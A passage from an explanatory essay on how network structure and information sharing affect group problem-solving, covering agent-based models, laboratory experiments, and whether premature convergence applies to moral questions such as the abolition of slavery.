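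The benefits of these mechanisms also do not simply add up, as Zollman found when he combined stubbornness with sparse links. Strong distrust between groups can lead to lasting polarization. The group that supplies the variety does not always benefit from it. In an earlier model of Wu's, a dominant group's beliefs stayed varied for longer because it ignored evidence from a marginalized group. But the marginalized group, which learned from both groups, was the one that became more likely to find the truth.

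### Similar people and pressure to conform

People tend to associate with others like themselves (homophily), which slows the spread of information between groups and so might preserve useful variety. Smaldino and colleagues describe an NK study by Gomez and Lazer in which a variety of starting solutions helped most when like-minded people were linked to each other. Each cluster could reach its own agreement while the population as a whole stayed varied.

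In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin studied homophily in a bandit model with options that succeed 49.9 and 50 percent of the time. In their main comparisons, 40 agents were split evenly between two social groups. In the most clustered networks, agents were eight times as likely to be linked to a member of their own group as to a member of the other, but the overall density of links stayed the same. Clustering helped the agents learn faster and made no appreciable difference to how often they eventually found the better option.

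Clustering became harmful once agents were also under pressure to conform to their own group. In this version, an agent values an option partly by its estimated success rate and partly by the share of her neighbours who belong to her group and chose it in the last round. When that share had a weight of only 0.4 percent, everyone ended up using the better option in about 90 percent of runs on random networks but only 60 percent on the most clustered ones. When agents also gave evidence from the other group a tenth of its normal weight, the figure for the most clustered networks fell to 45 percent.

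Such a small weight matters because the options' success rates differ by only 0.001. In a random network, about half of an agent's neighbours belong to her group. If they all use the worse option, they add 0.5 × 0.004, or 0.002, to the value she assigns to it. That is twice the true difference, so she would follow them even if she knew both success rates exactly. In the most clustered networks, nearly nine in ten neighbours belong to her group, and this addition can reach about 0.0035.

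This is consistent with Barkoczi and Galesic's finding that copying the most common solution can help. Their agents consider the most common solution but adopt it only if it scores higher than their current one. Fazelpour and Rubin's agents may choose an option they believe is worse because others like them have chosen it. The same advice could work either way, depending on whether people check it against their own situation or follow it to fit in.

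### How landscapes and bandits differ

Both bandit and NK models predict that on hard problems, a group that spreads its findings quickly will agree sooner but more often settle for a worse solution, unless something else keeps its members trying different things. In a bandit model, this happens because bad luck makes a good option look poor and the misleading result spreads. In the standard NK model, every score is exact, and the harm comes from spreading accurate news of a solution that is better than most but not the best.

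The remedies therefore differ too. In a bandit model, collecting more data before dropping an option protects a group. On a landscape, further testing of the leading solution will not reveal a better one that nobody has tried. The hospital in the example could measure its results for decades and learn only that 6 is better than 3, 4 or 5. To find a better solution, it needs to change three things at once or hear from a hospital that started with a different solution.

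The bandit result depends on options being hard to tell apart, while the landscape result depends on decisions interacting. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, point out that bandit models also don't represent how similar options are, so agents cannot move gradually from one idea to a similar one. They measure a landscape's difficulty by the chance that the best of several random starting points is on a hill other than the highest. For a single starting point in the hospital example, that chance is one half. In their simulations, the time a community took to agree roughly followed the average number of steps between its members, but its chance of finding the best answer followed neither that average nor how clustered the network was. Slowing a network down therefore does not guarantee a better answer.

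Huang (2023) argues in *Landscapes and Bandits* that the two kinds of model fit within a single framework. Both assume that people who have seen the same results will agree on which solution is better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* objects that even scientists who know the same facts sometimes disagree about the value of an approach, and that there may be no unique way to settle the disagreement. Families who disagree about the value of a few more weeks of life would score the hospital's eight combinations differently, so the highest point on one family's landscape could be a low point on another's.

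## Experiments on how connected human groups solve problems

According to the landscape models, a group that shares its solutions quickly will do better early on a hard problem but end up with a worse solution than a group that shares them slowly. Researchers have tested this by giving people puzzles and controlling who can see whose answers. Most of the experiments support the prediction, but a large one from 2012 found the opposite.

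### Experiments in which less contact helped

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had groups play a game in which each player guessed a number and received a score that the player's neighbours in the network could also see. According to Smaldino and colleagues' summary, fully connected groups did better when the scoring allowed only one good answer, and small-world networks did better when it allowed several. In a small-world network, most links join people who are close together and a few reach across the group, so different cliques can try different numbers for a while. Players also tended to converge on one answer when another was equally good, so their agreement was not evidence that the other answer was worse.

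The guessing game lets a player jump to any number at any time, so it leaves out an important feature of invention, that one invention can depend on others. Nobody could have built a wheelbarrow, which combines a lever with a wheel, before both existed. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a task with this kind of dependence. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection*, they asked 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, to find a cure for an imaginary virus. Each student had 72 attempts to mix a remedy from three ingredients, chosen from six at the start. Two particular mixtures each produced a new ingredient. One led to a series of better remedies (line A) and the other to a different series (line B). After the third new ingredient on either line, students could get further only by combining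 the two lines.

In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every attempt. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs. Students in these groups saw only their partner's remedies, except that in the second half of the experiment someone occasionally visited another pair.

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they stopped improving on their best remedy after 35 attempts. Six of the twelve reached the third ingredient on line A and four reached it on line B, but none reached it on both lines, while seven of the twelve partly connected groups did. If how the groups were connected made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would be in partly connected groups would be about 1 in 440.

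The fully connected groups got stuck because their members learned from one another quickly. Across the experiment, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery in almost 70 percent of cases. Once a whole group was well along one line of remedies, anyone who went back to start the other line had to accept worse remedies for a while.

Five partly connected groups failed, and in three of them all the pairs happened to follow the same line. The task was designed to reward variety, since the best remedies required both lines, and students could copy someone else's remedy without effort. Derex and Boyd expect that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups would lose skills and invent more slowly, so some intermediate amount of contact is probably best.

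Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map, over 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each. Members of some groups saw one another's latest routes in every round, others in every third round, and others never. In a second set of trials, players could also bring back their own best route with one click.

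| When players saw the others' routes | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per trial | Success rate when players could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact. They also found it slightly more often than groups with no contact, but that difference may have been due to chance. Their average route was clearly shorter than that of the groups with no contact and about as short as that of the groups with constant contact.

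Players in constant contact came close to the shortest route more often than players in occasional contact, but were less likely to improve from there. They were within two or three legs of it in 18.5 percent of rounds, and found a better route in only 2.9 percent of those rounds. Players in occasional contact came that close in 10.6 percent of rounds, and found a better route in 8.9 percent of those. Even the players with the best route in their group improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' worse routes, apparently because those routes contained good stretches that their own lacked.

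Letting players reload their best route had much the same effect as constant contact. They tried fewer routes, and the three kinds of group became almost equally successful. Breaks from contact seem to help only when people use them to try something new.

Everyone in a group of three can see everyone else, so the experiment cannot show how the shape of a larger network affects problem solving. Bernstein and colleagues also do not expect breaks in interaction to help on easy problems, which need little exploration, or on problems so irregular that borrowing part of a good solution is useless.

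Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, came closest to reproducing the landscape models with real people. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and ran eight pairs of contests. The two groups in each pair started with the same problem and the same solutions. In one group, everyone could see everyone else's solutions, while in the other, each member saw only those of four neighbours. Seven pairs used groups of ten, and the last used groups of twenty.

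The task was to choose which variables to include in a statistical model, such as one that predicts a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a member could add or remove a variable or copy someone else's model.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 percent better than in the sparse groups, because 64 percent of their members had immediately copied the best model available. By the end, the sparse group was ahead in all eight pairs, on both its best model and its average. If the network made no difference, the chance of one type of group winning all eight would be 1 in 128. The sparse groups' best models were on average 20 percent better than those of the fully connected groups. Four of the eight sparse groups found the best possible model, and none of the fully connected groups did.

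Members of the two kinds of group explored equally often. The sparse groups still found 36 percent more models, because their members explored from different places.

Brackbill and Centola built the assumptions of the landscape model into the software. If a change made someone's model worse, the program restored the old one, and a leader board showed them that others were doing better. The contests therefore show what happens when people search and copy in this way, but not how often they would do so on their own. The program showed members of the fully connected groups only the four best models, so that everyone had the same amount to read. Nearly everyone in such a group therefore saw the same short list, much as they would if they all asked one advisor for the best answer so far.

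### Experiments in which dense contact helped

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 players, who searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot. Groups did clearly better in efficient networks, where any two members are only a few steps apart, even though the map had several peaks, which should have favoured networks that spread information slowly. This main result contradicts Zollman's listing of the study among those in which limiting information helped.

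Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that the same network can help with one part of a problem and hinder another. They varied how clustered the networks were in groups of 16. People in highly clustered networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Detectives who all talk to one another, for example, might avoid collecting the same clue twice but soon suspect the same person. Smaldino and colleagues explain that the players gathered more varied information because they knew what their neighbours were doing and tried not to repeat it.

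People in contact with each other do not always pool what they know. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), which Smaldino and colleagues also describe, groups of university students chose the best of several candidates. Some facts about the candidates were known to everyone in the group and others to only some members. The facts that only some members knew did not affect the choice, because most people discussed only what others had already shared.

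### Estimates and central people

Estimating a number is a different kind of problem. In the usual experiment, nobody gathers new evidence after the start, and members can only combine what they already think. A common model of this process is DeGroot learning, in which each person repeatedly replaces a belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. Suppose that everyone gives equal weight to their own estimate and to each neighbour's, and that listening always goes both ways. If the network is in one piece, the group settles on a single number, and each person's first estimate counts towards it as follows:

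weight = (number of the person's neighbours + 1) / (sum of the same figure for all members)

In a simple example, ten people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Nine of them make guesses that average 100, and the tenth guesses 160. If everyone listens to everyone, each first guess has a weight of one tenth and the group settles on 106. The same happens if they sit in a ring and listen only to the two people beside them. But if the person who guessed 160 listens to all the others, and they listen only to her, her guess has a weight of 10/28 and the group settles on about 121.

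Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) and Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether real groups behave this way. Zollman reports that in both experiments, the first guesses of the best-connected people pulled the group's estimate towards them. This influence is not necessarily harmful, because in the model, a group whose members differ in reliability does best when the more reliable ones have more connections. A shared source can improve people's estimates if it is better informed than they are, but it can also spoil an otherwise good average if it is wrong.

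*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* examines how a central source affects a group that is still searching for solutions, which the earlier results do not show. It finds that centralized networks help when information flows both ways, but not in the one-way arrangements common online, where many people follow a small core. A chatbot that advises families without learning how their decisions turned out is closer to the one-way arrangement.

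In one of the estimation experiments by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), small-world networks produced smaller errors than complete networks, both for individuals and for the group. DeGroot learning, in which people average one another's estimates, predicts that a complete network will be among the best because nobody has more influence than anyone else. Simple averaging therefore can't fully explain how people in that experiment used one another's estimates.

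The evidence on sharing estimates is mixed, even in groups where nobody is central. Bernstein and colleagues cite experiments in which sharing helped because people with poor, hesitant guesses moved towards the average. But *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* cites work by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of opinion, increased the group's error and made people overconfident.

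People often see what others chose without seeing why. Economists study this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Players take turns drawing a few marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose everyone draws three and the first player says red. She must have drawn at least two reds. If the next player draws two blues and one red, the two draws together either tie or favour red. After two announcements of red, a player with that draw has good reason to say red too, and the people after him learn very little from his announcement about what he drew.

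According to Zollman, laboratory groups do waste information in roughly this way. Some players help those after them by ignoring earlier announcements and announcing what their own marbles suggest. Others make things worse by treating late announcements as new evidence, although these mostly repeat earlier ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

The search experiments used different kinds of problems. Mason, Jones and Goldstone showed in a single study that dense networks suit easy problems and less efficient networks suit problems that need wide exploration. But difficulty alone does not explain why efficient networks did better in Mason and Watts's experiment, because its map was meant to be hard. Derex and Boyd point out that players could move from any spot on that map to any other. A group stuck on a low peak could escape with one lucky jump, whereas a group far along line A could not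 jump to the end of line B. Free movement can't be the whole explanation either, because players in the guessing game could also jump anywhere, and small-world networks still did better there when the game had several good answers.

People also do not always copy as the agents in the models do. Smaldino and colleagues note that players in Mason and Watts's best-connected groups kept trying different things. If people do this without encouragement, a dense network gives them useful information without much reducing the variety of what they try. Brackbill and Centola steered people towards copying and improving in small steps, and their dense groups did worse than the sparser ones every time. They argue that earlier experiments conflicted partly because they relaxed these assumptions. In their own data, members of both kinds of group explored equally often but differed in how widely their starting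 points were spread, so counting how often people explore is not enough to explain the results.

*Copy or collaborate* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) uses a simulation to suggest another explanation. Its agents can either copy their best neighbour, as Lazer and Friedman's agents do, or collaborate. An agent who collaborates keeps her own solution and asks her neighbours, who have different skills, how they would improve it. When 16 agents only copied, they did better in a line, where each had at most two neighbours, than in a complete network. The complete network was better when they only collaborated.

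This would explain Mason and Watts's result if their players used one another's scores as clues about where to look next, not just as answers to copy. It also depends on neighbours noticing different things. A million people who all ask the same advisor how to improve their plans would probably gain less than Akçakır's agents did, even if none of them copied anyone.

Whether copying helps also depends on whether groups are scored on their best solution or their average one. In Akçakır's model, agents who only copied had a worse best solution than agents who worked alone, but a better average, because those with poor solutions could replace them with better ones. Bernstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared constant contact with none. A company that needs one good design may care only about the best solution. A hospital system has to care about the average, since patients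 get the treatment their own hospital uses.

Brackbill and Centola's results depended on when the groups were compared. The dense groups had the higher average after one round, but by the end the sparse groups were ahead on both best and average, so the choice between those measures does not explain the results. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups also led until the pairs in the other groups began to visit one another. An experimenter who stops early will therefore tend to find that dense contact helps.

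Several results suggest that groups do better when their members work independently first and connect later. Akçakır and colleagues found that agents in well-connected networks could get the benefits of both collaborating and copying if they collaborated first. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reports that networks that gradually become denser can outperform any fixed network, because people explore on their own before they pool their findings. Derex and Boyd's pairs followed a similar sequence.

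All these explanations may be partly right. The experiments all differ in task, group size, network and copying rules, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes to the results.

### Problems with a known score

In almost all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or could score every answer exactly. In most of the search tasks, players also saw the scores, so they could easily agree on the best solution. Without a visible score, people might copy less because nobody could tell who was ahead, and the group might stay varied for longer. Or they might copy whoever seemed most confident and agree just as quickly on something worse. Experiments that display a score can't show which would happen.

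The groups were also small. Apart from the guessing game, the search experiments used groups of 3 to 20 people. Zollman notes that researchers can rearrange the links among five or ten people in a laboratory but not among all the users of a social network. To study large societies, they have to rely on models or what they can observe outside the laboratory.

Finally, the players lost very little when an attempt failed. Half of the participants in the route experiment earned between $15 and $23, and the data scientists could win at most $10. A player who tried a strange route lost 50 seconds. A family that tries an unusual kind of care for a dying parent cannot try again, so it may explore much less than these players did.

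## Whether moral questions resemble the problems in the models

Moral decisions don't come with a score like the one players see in a laboratory. After a family makes a decision about a dying parent, relatives who lived through the same weeks may argue for years about whether they chose well. The models apply to moral questions only if some moral answers are better than others, experience gives people evidence about which ones are better, and some of that evidence comes only from practices that somebody has adopted. Without that last condition, people could compare all the options by argument, including those nobody had tried.

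### Learning from practice

Mill's view in *On Liberty* (1859) is close to transient diversity. He argued that people can learn the worth of a way of life only by living it. He wanted people to be free to try unusual practices so that, in time, it would become clear which deserved to become customs. He thought agreement desirable only when it came from the fullest and freest comparison of opposing opinions.

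Mill also worried that better communication was making people alike by bringing the inhabitants of distant places into contact. He wrote that classes and trades that had once lived in different worlds now read the same things and had the same hopes and fears. He credited Europe's progress to nations and classes that had taken many different paths and eventually accepted what was good in one another's. Derex and Boyd's pairs of students, who worked apart and then visited one another, did something similar. Mill's historical evidence is much weaker than theirs, though. His warning example was China, which he wrongly believed had stood still for thousands of years.

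Two of Mill's other reasons for valuing variety have no counterpart in the models. He thought that choosing for oneself exercises the mind, which benefits even someone who ends up following custom. He also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. A custom may rest on sound experience and still be wrong for a particular person. On such matters a society should find out which practice suits whom rather than converge on a single one.

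The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed the idea of experiments in living into an account of how societies learn. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that people often deliberate carefully about a decision and then regret it once they live with the result. Thought experiments deserve even less trust, because the person imagining the case doesn't have to make the choice. A society therefore has to try out its rules and see whether the people living under them find the results acceptable. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can help a family imagine a death at home, but the family may still be surprised by what it is like.

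Fear of change makes it more important to try changes out. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Sauer cites predictions that same-sex marriage would damage the institution of marriage and that interracial marriage would bring social chaos. Neither happened, but Sauer thinks people needed to see the changes in practice before they could believe they were safe.

Argument can also correct moral mistakes without anyone having to try out a new practice, as one of Anderson's examples suggests. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet demanded immediate equal rights for women but proposed that most enslaved people wait decades for their freedom. Anderson blames bias and too much reliance on imagined consequences, but anyone who compared Condorcet's two positions could have noticed the inconsistency. For such mistakes, fast and wide sharing is an advantage, as it was in Borg and colleagues'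 simulations. An argument about one practice often bears on its rivals too, which removes one of the conditions for the harm in the bandit models.

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as something that people invented and have worked on together for tens of thousands of years. As Sauer explains, Kitcher thinks the function of morality is to remedy "altruism failures", cases in which people's limited concern for one another leads to conflict and pain. On this view, a moral rule is an improvement if it serves that function better, just as wheels have improved over the centuries without becoming more true.

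Critics doubt that this function covers everything people count as moral progress. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that it leaves out concern for those who have little to offer in return, such as severely disabled people and animals. Sauer answers that families will campaign for their disabled relatives, but this answer does not cover animals. Catherine Wilson observes that a society may hold together well by assigning people to rigid and unjust roles. Such a society scores highly if the function is only to keep the peace. So people who agree that morality has a function may still disagree about the score.

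### The abolition of slavery

Slavery is a clear case of long-lasting agreement on a bad practice. Very few people condemned it three hundred years ago. According to Anderson's *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century.

Part of this history fits the models well. Sauer quotes Anderson's estimate that about 95 percent of the world's people had worked under some form of compulsion, such as slavery, serfdom or debt bondage. Many observers expected production to collapse if nobody forced people to work. People could not settle this by argument, because hardly anyone had seen a large economy run on free labour. Abolitionists got their evidence from trials, for example by comparing sugar production by enslaved workers in Cuba with production by free workers in Jamaica.

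People also learned from the trials what freedom required. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery ended, and the freed people contested its terms. Anderson (2014) finds in *The Quest for Free Labor* that they won more freedom this way than they would have had under the principles many white abolitionists had worked out in advance.

Even before abolition, people could learn something by comparing the slave South with the free North. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that a continuous stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went south and asked to become slaves. If the whole continent had agreed on slavery, slaves would have had no free North to escape to, and this evidence would have been much harder to get.

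Other parts of the history do not fit the models. In a bandit model, an agent who sees a result always learns from it. John Newton, who was deeply religious, worked in the slave trade and saw its results for years. But according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only late in life, after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Anderson argues that power and privilege bias people's moral judgment, so those who suffer under a practice have to disrupt it before its beneficiaries will listen. She calls such disruption "contention", and it includes strikes, boycotts and escapes. Slaveholders profited from the worse option, but the models leave out contention because all their agents want the group to find the better one.

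Slavery and freedom were also nothing like two slot machines with almost equal payouts, and bad luck did not make freedom look worse. The sugar comparison answered a practical objection, but slavery would still have been wrong if free workers had produced less sugar.

Isolation did not help much either. For thousands of years, the world's societies had little contact and very different customs, yet almost all of them tolerated slavery. 80,000 Hours reports the historian Christopher Brown's view that no enduring campaign against it arose before the British one of the 1700s, which suggests that abolition was not inevitable. But a campaign that succeeds worldwide leaves little room for later ones to arise independently, which weakens the inference. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects the timing of the British movement with the American Revolution and its aftermath. Sparse contact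 may protect a new moral view once someone holds it, but it does not reliably produce one.

Communication can also break up a bad consensus. As Sauer notes, people sometimes follow a cruel custom only because they wrongly believe that their neighbours approve of it. Parents may have their daughters' genitals cut even though nearly every family in the village would rather stop. In that case, more sharing reveals existing disagreement, and an advisor that accurately reported people's private doubts would do good.

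The campaign against slavery also polarized people. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, Ryrie (2015) describes how the old consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil broke down as some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully and others began to defend it as an ideal. This kind of disagreement does not simply resolve once people have the evidence, and in the United States it ended in a civil war.

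### Who pays for the delay

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies, as History Reclaimed recounts. Someone born into slavery in a British colony in 1807 was about 26 when the act passed. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the trade in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that slavery itself should continue for a while, according to an essay from the Acton Institute. Most Latin American countries freed their slaves gradually, partly to spare the owners a sudden loss. Anderson objects that these schemes neglected the people who still had to work without pay.

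Britain's debate over slavery shows a serious problem with valuing disagreement for what it teaches. Players in the laboratory who tried something strange took the losses themselves, but the delay while Britain debated harmed enslaved people, who had no say in how long it lasted.

Mill would answer that people may experiment only at their own risk and without injuring others. That rules out slavery and permits most families to choose between hospital and hospice. But it gives little guidance where people disagree about whether a practice is a private choice or injures someone, as they do about abortion and killing animals for food.

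However, faster agreement would not always have helped the victims. In 1700, a system that moved everyone towards the prevailing opinion would have moved them towards accepting slavery. The enslaved needed the few dissenters to persist, and they needed everyone else to act quickly once the case against slavery was clear. These two needs are compatible, because a society can forbid a practice while leaving people free to argue about it. Letting a disputed practice continue is much harder to defend than letting the argument continue, except where people willingly choose each option and bear most of the risk themselves.

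### What the main theories of morality imply

Philosophers disagree about what could make a moral view correct, and premature convergence means something different on each of their accounts. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks about them. Constructivists hold that moral principles are correct because people would agree to them under suitable conditions. Anti-realists deny that there are mind-independent moral facts, though many still think that moral views can improve. Kitcher's functional account is one explanation of how they can, and subjectivism is another. Subjectivists hold that the better outcome is the one a person prefers or would prefer after reflection.

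| View | What makes an answer better | What can serve as evidence | What premature convergence would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | It fits the moral facts | Reasoning, intuition or experience, if these are sensitive to the facts | Agreeing on a falsehood |
| Constructivism | Everyone affected could accept it | Whether people who live under a rule accept it | Agreeing before some of those affected have had their say |
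| Functional anti-realism | It serves morality's function better | Whether conflict and suffering decrease | Keeping a poor practice when a better one was within reach |
| Subjectivism | The person would prefer it after reflection | The person's own experience and reflection | Giving up the search before finding it |

Under realism, a moral mistake is easy to define, but trying out a practice may not reveal it. If people can know the moral facts by reflection alone, the case for trying out different practices is much weaker. Constructivism fits the models better. Anderson describes right and wrong in terms of the principles that "we can will together", and thinks that finding out what people can accept is partly an empirical matter. Living under a rule can show people that they can't accept it, even if it looked acceptable beforehand.

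Shared advisors create a difficulty for constructivists. If millions of people accept a rule after hearing the same argument for it from the same system, their agreement is weaker evidence that people could accept the rule under good conditions. The advisor may have changed what they were willing to accept, much as a leading question can change a witness's answer.

Sauer rejects the common realist argument that growing moral agreement is a sign that people are discovering moral facts. Where there are facts to discover, he argues, we should expect much disagreement, because the truth is hard to find. For example, a few physicists understand the basic laws of nature, while most other people have never heard of them or believe something else. In morality, Sauer finds wide agreement on fundamentals from the start, so there is no convergence for realists to explain.

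Sauer cites a study in which Oliver Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping kin and dividing goods fairly. People considered these kinds of cooperation good in 99.9 percent of cases. Sauer also cites a survey of 25,863 people in 44 countries, who recognized the same basic set of values but ranked them differently. Realists can reply that people also agree about many plain facts, such as whether it is raining, and nobody takes that agreement as a reason to doubt the facts. Sauer anticipates this reply, but it still limits the comparison with physics.

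This agreement makes moral questions more like the problems in the models, whatever it implies about realism. If people share their basic values, many of their disputes are about which practice serves those values best, and experience can help settle that. For example, a socialist and a capitalist may both care about the poor but disagree about which economic system helps them more.

But Sauer sets aside differences in emphasis, which can determine what people choose. Suppose two families agree that hospice care rates 9 out of 10 for comfort and 4 for time together, while hospital care rates 5 and 8. The first family gives comfort 70 percent of the weight and time together 30 percent, so it scores hospice at 7.5 and hospital at 5.9. The second reverses the weights and scores them at 5.5 and 7.1. The families know all the facts and share both values, yet they rank the options differently,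 and further trials would not change that. People can also agree on general values and still have terrible practices. A slaveholding society could praise fairness and loyalty while denying them to the people it enslaved.

### Simulations of moral disagreement

Philosophers have also used simulations to ask whether lasting disagreement is evidence against moral facts. According to the argument from disagreement, if moral facts influenced our opinions, people would disagree no more about ethics than about chemistry. Johan Gustafsson and Martin Peterson (2010) tested this with a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause. *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?* (Vallinder and Olsson 2013) describes the test and replies to it.

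In the Hegselmann-Krause model, each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. Gustafsson and Peterson take it to represent how praiseworthy an action is. In every round, each person considers the opinions that lie close to her own and changes her opinion as follows:

new opinion = α × T + (1 − α) × (average of her own and the nearby opinions)

T is the truth, and α is how strongly it attracts a person's opinion. In one simulation by Hegselmann and Krause, 100 people started with random opinions, T was 0.25, and people took account only of opinions within 0.05 of their own. They formed separate clusters that never agreed when α was 0, but when α was 0.1, the clusters that formed at first gradually moved towards the truth.

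If everyone in a group already holds the opinion 0.65, the average is also 0.65, and the attraction of the truth removes a tenth of the remaining error in each round. The error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, then to about 0.32, and after 22 rounds only about a tenth of the original error is left.

Gustafsson and Peterson added influential authorities, political upheavals and random changes of mind to their simulations, and the simulated people still reached consensus quickly if the truth attracted them even slightly. Since real people still disagree about abortion and capital punishment, Gustafsson and Peterson concluded that the argument from disagreement deserves to be taken more seriously.

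In their model, premature convergence cannot last if the truth attracts everyone, because a society that agrees on the wrong answer will drift away from it even if nobody dissents or tries anything new. If the truth attracts nobody but people listen widely enough, they still reach a consensus, but it will be correct only by luck. Neither case resembles a bandit model, in which the truth can correct people's opinions only while someone is still using the better option.

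Vallinder and Olsson re-examined the argument using Laputa, a simulation program that Angere and Olsson developed. In Laputa, a moral claim is either true or false, and each person has a degree of belief in it. People consult their own moral judgment, which is right with a fixed probability, and exchange arguments. They also keep track of how much they trust one another.

Vallinder and Olsson simulated 100,000 societies for each setting. When people's moral judgment was no better than chance, the average society split about evenly. When it was right 75 percent of the time, a majority usually came to believe the truth, but a substantial minority did not. A 70-30 split is therefore compatible with moral facts that influence people.

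Realists can explain even an equal split. People with reliable judgment may start out distrusting one another, or trusting only their own group. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure of a claim and hears an argument for it from a person whose messages she expects to be right only 38 percent of the time. Her odds are 1.5, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by 0.38/0.62, which lowers her belief to about 48 percent. Two people who lean towards the same claim can drive each other apart in this way, because each treats the other's arguments for it as evidence against it. They also come to trust each other even less.

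Vallinder and Olsson suggest that most deep moral conflicts are closer to a 70-30 split than an even one, and that this supports the existence of moral facts. Their example is capital punishment, which most nations have rejected. But a country's laws are a poor measure of its people's opinions. The size of a majority can also mislead, since by the same reasoning, opinion in 1700 would have counted in favour of slavery.

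An important difference between Laputa and the bandit models is that people can consult their moral judgment at any time, whatever practices their society has adopted, so evidence about an abandoned option is always available. The program also treats every argument a person hears as new and independent. That assumption fails when two people repeat what they heard from the same chatbot.

The simulation in *Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, has no moral truth for people to find. It treats values as tools that a society uses to recognize and solve moral problems. A society adopts technologies to meet its needs, and those technologies may have harmful side effects. If the society lacks the relevant value, it may not see the harm as a problem until the harm becomes too severe to ignore, and then a new value may emerge. For example, a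 society might burn coal for a long time before it comes to value sustainability and switches to wind power.

The Delft simulation reproduced the relative stability of values over time, differences in how open societies are to change, moral revolutions, and lock-in. The two researchers define lock-in as the continued use of a morally unacceptable technology and compare it with the QWERTY keyboard, which remains standard because so many people are used to it, although its layout is said to be inefficient. A society could keep a harmful practice for similar reasons long after most people came to dislike it, so agreeing on the right view may not be enough to end it.

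The Delft simulation does not require moral truth, but it assumes that some situations are moral problems before anybody recognizes them. A strict subjectivist might reject that assumption. The simulation represents values as properties of a whole society, so it cannot show whether closer connections between people would make them overlook a problem for longer. De Wildt and van de Poel themselves say that reproducing these patterns does not show that real values change in this way.

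### Disagreement that may never end

This leaves open whether moral disagreement should end. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

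Leibo and colleagues point to disagreements that seem to persist despite education, information and time to think. They also argue that people usually can't tell which of their own rules are essential to cooperation and which are local custom, since breaking either kind brings the same punishment. On their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together without requiring shared values. An advisor that gave everyone the same moral opinions would do harm even if nobody was searching for a common answer, because it would override the norms of particular communities.

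This challenges the four-step argument, since diversity that never ends is not transient. But Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from those that arise from incompatible values, and the models could still apply to the first group. They also describe institutions as tools that people developed through trial and error. Two communities that will never agree about God can still learn which way of running a shared school causes less conflict, and they could settle too early on a bad one.

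The approach of Leibo and colleagues is least convincing where a community's norms harm members who cannot leave. Managing the conflict between slaveholders and abolitionists would have kept the peace at the expense of the enslaved. Leibo and colleagues do defend widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but they regard these as practical safeguards for coexistence. A critic of slavery would say it was wrong even where it caused no unrest.

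Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), doubt for other reasons that people will converge on the right view. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it. If moral realism is true, they argue, the correct view would probably seem strange or even alien to most people, who might refuse to act on it or avoid learning about it. If anti-realism is true, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same view.

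Moorhouse and MacAskill do not find present agreement reassuring. People with different values all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, and they may disagree much more once they have plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but if they walk a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they end up far apart.

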